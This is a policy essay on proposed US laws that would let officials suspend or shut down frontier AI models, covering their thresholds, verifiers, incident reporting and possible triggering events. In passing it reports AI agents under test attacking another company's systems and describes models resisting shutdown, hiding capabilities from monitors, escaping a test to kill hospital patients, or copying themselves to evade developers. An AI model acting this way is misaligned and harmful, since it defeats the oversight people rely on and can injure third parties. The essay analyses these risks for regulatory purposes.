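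Other governments have met different conditions. The European Commission can already order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, so it mainly lacks a reason to take the political risk. Britain's AI Security Institute has experienced testers, but it works by agreement with the companies and cannot block a release. China's regulator can block a chatbot's public release, though its 2023 rules did not cover models that a company does not offer to the public. Neither the EU nor China could stop an American company from training a dangerous model.

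### Three bills

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the bill before Congress that comes closest to a general stop-order law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations.

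The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must also do one of three things: help someone with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; commit a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending".

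The word "imminent" adds almost nothing if read literally, because any foreseeable risk that exists today is a present one. A company's lawyers would reply that Congress must have meant harm that is about to happen. A model that could help a terrorist make a virus next year would probably qualify under the literal reading but not under theirs.

The Secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. He would have to let the developer respond and fix the problem first, unless the danger left no time. The order would lapse after 45 days at most. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, but courts could not review it at this stage except on constitutional grounds. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary would need a written finding and a final order. The final order would last 90 days, and he could renew it only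 with a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

Had these rules applied in June, Anthropic would have been entitled to the government's evidence, and Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days. The bill would also make such orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A letter like the one of June 12 would be unenforceable if it gave that reason. Officials could probably still use export law by giving another reason, such as foreign espionage.

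The bill could soon become obsolete because the Secretary, who writes the rules, could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, the Secretary would have no authority over it until Congress amended the law.

On November 19 Trahan released an outline of a new version. The July text would have barred states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. The outline would keep state laws that protect people better than the federal law. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, the new version would also widen incident reporting. Developers would face disclosure and audit duties when they use AI to design its own successors with few people involved (recursive self-improvement). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Trahan had not published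 the full text by the end of November, so nobody outside the negotiations could tell whether the emergency power would stay the same.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on the same day that the FRONTIER Act was introduced. It would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their largest AI systems, and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes this as a power over any system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The power in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is narrower, because the Secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has already occurred.

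Some covered incidents involve at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage from something the developer or operator did not intend. Others require no harm, so an order issued after one of them would come before a disaster. For example, a model might interfere with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hide a capability from its monitors, or pursue a goal that nobody gave it.

But none of this applies to incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was testing its agents when they attacked Hugging Face. The company could argue that the exclusion covered the attack, and the government could answer that the test was no longer controlled once the agents reached somebody else's computers. The drafters probably weren't thinking of this case, because their text is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. In August Lieu still cited the hacks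 as a reason to pass the bill that year, as his office reported in *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a much stronger bill, which would ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause all advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules and begun reviewing models. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders's office, defines a superintelligent system as one that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A company that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", and an individual would face up to 20 years in prison.

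Under this bill, the pause would apply to everyone from the start, so no official would have to decide to stop a particular company. That removes much of the personal risk that makes officials wait. But a pause on everything is expensive if the danger turns out to be small, and it could last for years, because Congress would have to fund the agency and the president would have to staff it. A regulator and a company could also easily disagree about whether today's best models already meet the bill's definition by matching people across a broad range of tasks. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support the bill would get, and it has little chance while Trump is president.

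| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What allows the government to act | An imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has occurred, with or without harm | The law itself |
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | Congress, then a new agency |
| What can be halted | Development, release and internal use | Operation of the model and access to it | Superintelligence, and all advanced development during the pause |
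| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | No fixed limit | Permanent ban; pause until rules exist |

Congress has not passed any of the three bills. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the FRONTIER Act went to committee the day it was introduced and had not moved by early September, though Crowell & Moring counted 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. All three bills lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

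### Evaluators who cannot say no

The FRONTIER Act would also require the richest developers to hire an independent, government-licensed verifier to assess their safety measures. It would cover companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. For smaller problems, the verifier would recommend corrections, and the developer would have 14 days to explain what it would do about them. The sponsors' account of the bill, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), mentions no power for the verifier to delay a release in the meantime.

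Critics of such schemes say that an evaluator who cannot block a release controls very little. By contrast, the steamboat inspectors of 1852 could keep a boat from carrying passengers, and after 1938 the FDA could object to a drug before anyone sold it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, objects that the government would hear about many failures that hurt nobody, such as a model escaping its developer's control, but could act only on very large dangers.

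This objection is fair when a company is in a hurry and a verifier thinks the danger is serious but cannot honestly call it "imminent", which is where the bill is weakest. But giving private verifiers a veto would cause other problems. Developers would look for a lenient verifier, much as steamboat owners chose their inspectors under the 1838 law, and voters could not remove a verifier who blocked a useful model for bad reasons. A written referral may also be hard to ignore. President Ford's aides felt unable to reject the 1976 swine flu memo because they thought it would leak, and a Secretary of Commerce who ignored a verifier's warning would be in the same position.

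### Incident reports and state laws

Mandatory incident reporting has wider support than stop orders. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants developers to report promptly when they lose control of agents, find dangerous cyber capabilities, suffer failures of critical safeguards or see unsafe recursive self-improvement. The FRONTIER Act would require reports on lost control and stolen weights, among other things, and the Kill Switch Act would allow 15 days for a report. Representative Deborah Ross's milder bill would only help people report flaws voluntarily. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, but the companies can decline.

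The length of a reporting deadline matters less than the event that starts it. OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible for an attack that had ended a week earlier. A 48-hour rule would have produced a report by July 22 and a 15-day rule by August 4, both too late to help Hugging Face during the attack. Anthropic did not disclose its earliest intrusions, from April, until the end of July. A reporting rule does not make developers notice intrusions sooner, so it would need a companion rule requiring them to monitor their agents closely enough to do so.

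New York's reporting requirement for frontier AI will take effect before any federal one does. The state's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois also passed a frontier safety bill in 2026. These laws mainly require disclosure, so a state official who learned of a dangerous model would have to persuade the company or the federal government to stop it.

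Federal legislators have twice proposed overriding state AI laws. A June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have frozen them for three years, and 203 state lawmakers, almost evenly split between the parties, signed a letter against it. The override in the July bill was aimed at laws like those of New York, California and Illinois, according to Trahan's summary. Her November outline drops most of the override. This change makes the bill easier for Democrats to support but gives companies less reason to want it, since one national rulebook was the main thing they stood to gain.

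### Four events that could change this

The estimates below are judgements that assume each event happens in 2027, before Congress has passed a stop-order law. Without any of these events, the chance of such a law by the end of 2027 is perhaps 10 percent.

| Event | Binding federal order against particular models within a month | Law with a stop-order power within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths clearly caused by an AI system | 40% | 50% |
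| Costly failure in finance or infrastructure, without deaths | 25% | 25% |
| Capability jump demonstrated to officials | 40% | 15% |
| Joint request by leading companies | 5% | 30% |

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test, shuts down equipment in a hospital and kills 30 patients, and investigators use the logs to identify whose model it was. Such harm would no longer be only a forecast. The families would have a strong reason to organize, and officials would face more blame for waiting than for acting. The legal gap would remain, but bills to close it are already written, as they were before the *Moselle* exploded and before the elixir deaths. Congress would most likely require testing and incident reports and add a stop order resembling the Kill Switch Act, whose threshold of ten deaths would be met.

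An immediate order is less likely than not, because the company would probably withdraw the model itself. Trump might also prefer another voluntary accord, as he did in September. The chance of a law falls, perhaps by half, if the hospital had altered the model or the agent ran on weights that anyone could download, because the developer could then blame someone else. If a Chinese competitor were close, companies could argue that the law should cover only released models, so that training could continue. If the model that killed people were Chinese, Congress would be more likely to ban it and spend money on American ones.

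A financial failure would reach officials before it reached voters. If AI agents froze a payments network for three days and cost businesses $5 billion, the Treasury would be involved within hours. Bank supervisors already have the power to tell banks what they may connect to their systems, so they could keep AI agents away from payments without acting against the developer, much as they discouraged a bank from issuing Facebook's currency. This is the most likely result, and it would protect the banks but leave the same model on sale to everyone else.

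A law aimed at developers would be harder to pass, because losses spread over thousands of firms are less compelling than deaths and because the fault would probably lie in several companies' software. The damage would easily pass the Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold, but the FRONTIER Act counts damage to property and excludes falls in share prices, so a market crash set off by AI trading agents might not qualify even if investors lost hundreds of billions of dollars. If officials suspected a foreign government, they would spend more on cyber defence and be less willing to slow the American companies that supply it.

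Officials who see a jump in capability for themselves can act without a change in public opinion. The June order showed that doubtful legal authority may not stop them for the first few weeks. But the evidence would probably be secret, and Congress seldom legislates on what its members cannot describe to voters. Control would therefore be quick, limited to one or two companies, and easy to reverse. The government might restrict foreign access, as it did in June, or use its buying power to get the model for itself.

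What the demonstration showed would matter as much as how impressive it was. A model that could break into any power station would make officials think about what China could do with one and want to stay ahead. A model that copied itself to outside computers and hid from its developer would make them afraid of the model itself. Only the second demonstration would give a government much reason to stop its own companies. If American officials thought China was a year behind, they could accept a pause of some months. If they thought it was only a month behind, they would probably hurry, unless both governments had seen the same behaviour and feared it enough to agree on limits.

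A joint request for limits from the leading AI companies would reduce industry opposition and make it easier for officials to defend imposing them, but it would not be enough alone. In May 2026 the leading companies had reportedly all agreed to voluntary reviews, and Trump still cancelled the signing. Investors, chipmakers and companies that publish their models' weights might also oppose the request. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google asked for limits and Meta and xAI did not, the request would look like an attempt to hold back competitors.

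The companies would most likely get compulsory testing close to what they already do, with a stop order that officials could use only in extreme cases. They would be more credible if they asked for a power that could halt their own training runs. This scenario is also the most vulnerable to foreign progress. A company might accept a rule that slows all its American rivals equally, but some of the signatories would probably change their minds if a Chinese laboratory released a model as good as theirs while Congress was debating.

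### Dates to watch

The companies that signed the White House Accord face deadlines on December 31 and January 31, 2027, and they aim to have their board oversight committees meet by the January deadline. Meeting these deadlines would reveal little about the chance of a binding law. An auditor's public refusal to approve a company's controls would matter more, because it would show whether the company or the White House responds to a bad audit. If a company missed the deadlines without consequences, voluntary oversight would be harder to defend, but that would influence Congress more than the president.

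The new Congress meets in January. In September Trahan and Representative Don Beyer led a bipartisan push for House leaders to act immediately on AI, and Democrats will soon control which bills get a vote. The most informative sign would be whether the full text of Trahan's new bill still lets the Secretary halt training and internal use, or only public release. If Obernolte and at least four Republican senators backed a version that covers all three, the 10 percent estimate should rise to about 20 percent. If the committees spent the spring on hearings and data centers, it should fall to about 5 percent.

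The Super Intelligence Force is due to recommend in about February what role the federal government should have in regulation. Trump has ruled out federal rules, so a recommendation for more voluntary standards would change little. If his advisers asked for a stop-order law, his veto would probably no longer be the main obstacle, and 35 percent would be a reasonable estimate of the chance of control before a disaster. A recommendation to override state laws without replacing them would lower that chance, although the Democratic majorities could block the override.

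Some useful evidence could come at any time. If another incident like the one at Hugging Face were followed by no new law or order within six months, that would suggest that small failures no longer prompt anyone to act. The European Commission could also use its power to make a developer withdraw a popular model that has not yet hurt anybody. If it kept the order in place after customers complained, American officials would have their first recent example of a government that stopped a leading AI model under a clear law and survived the criticism.
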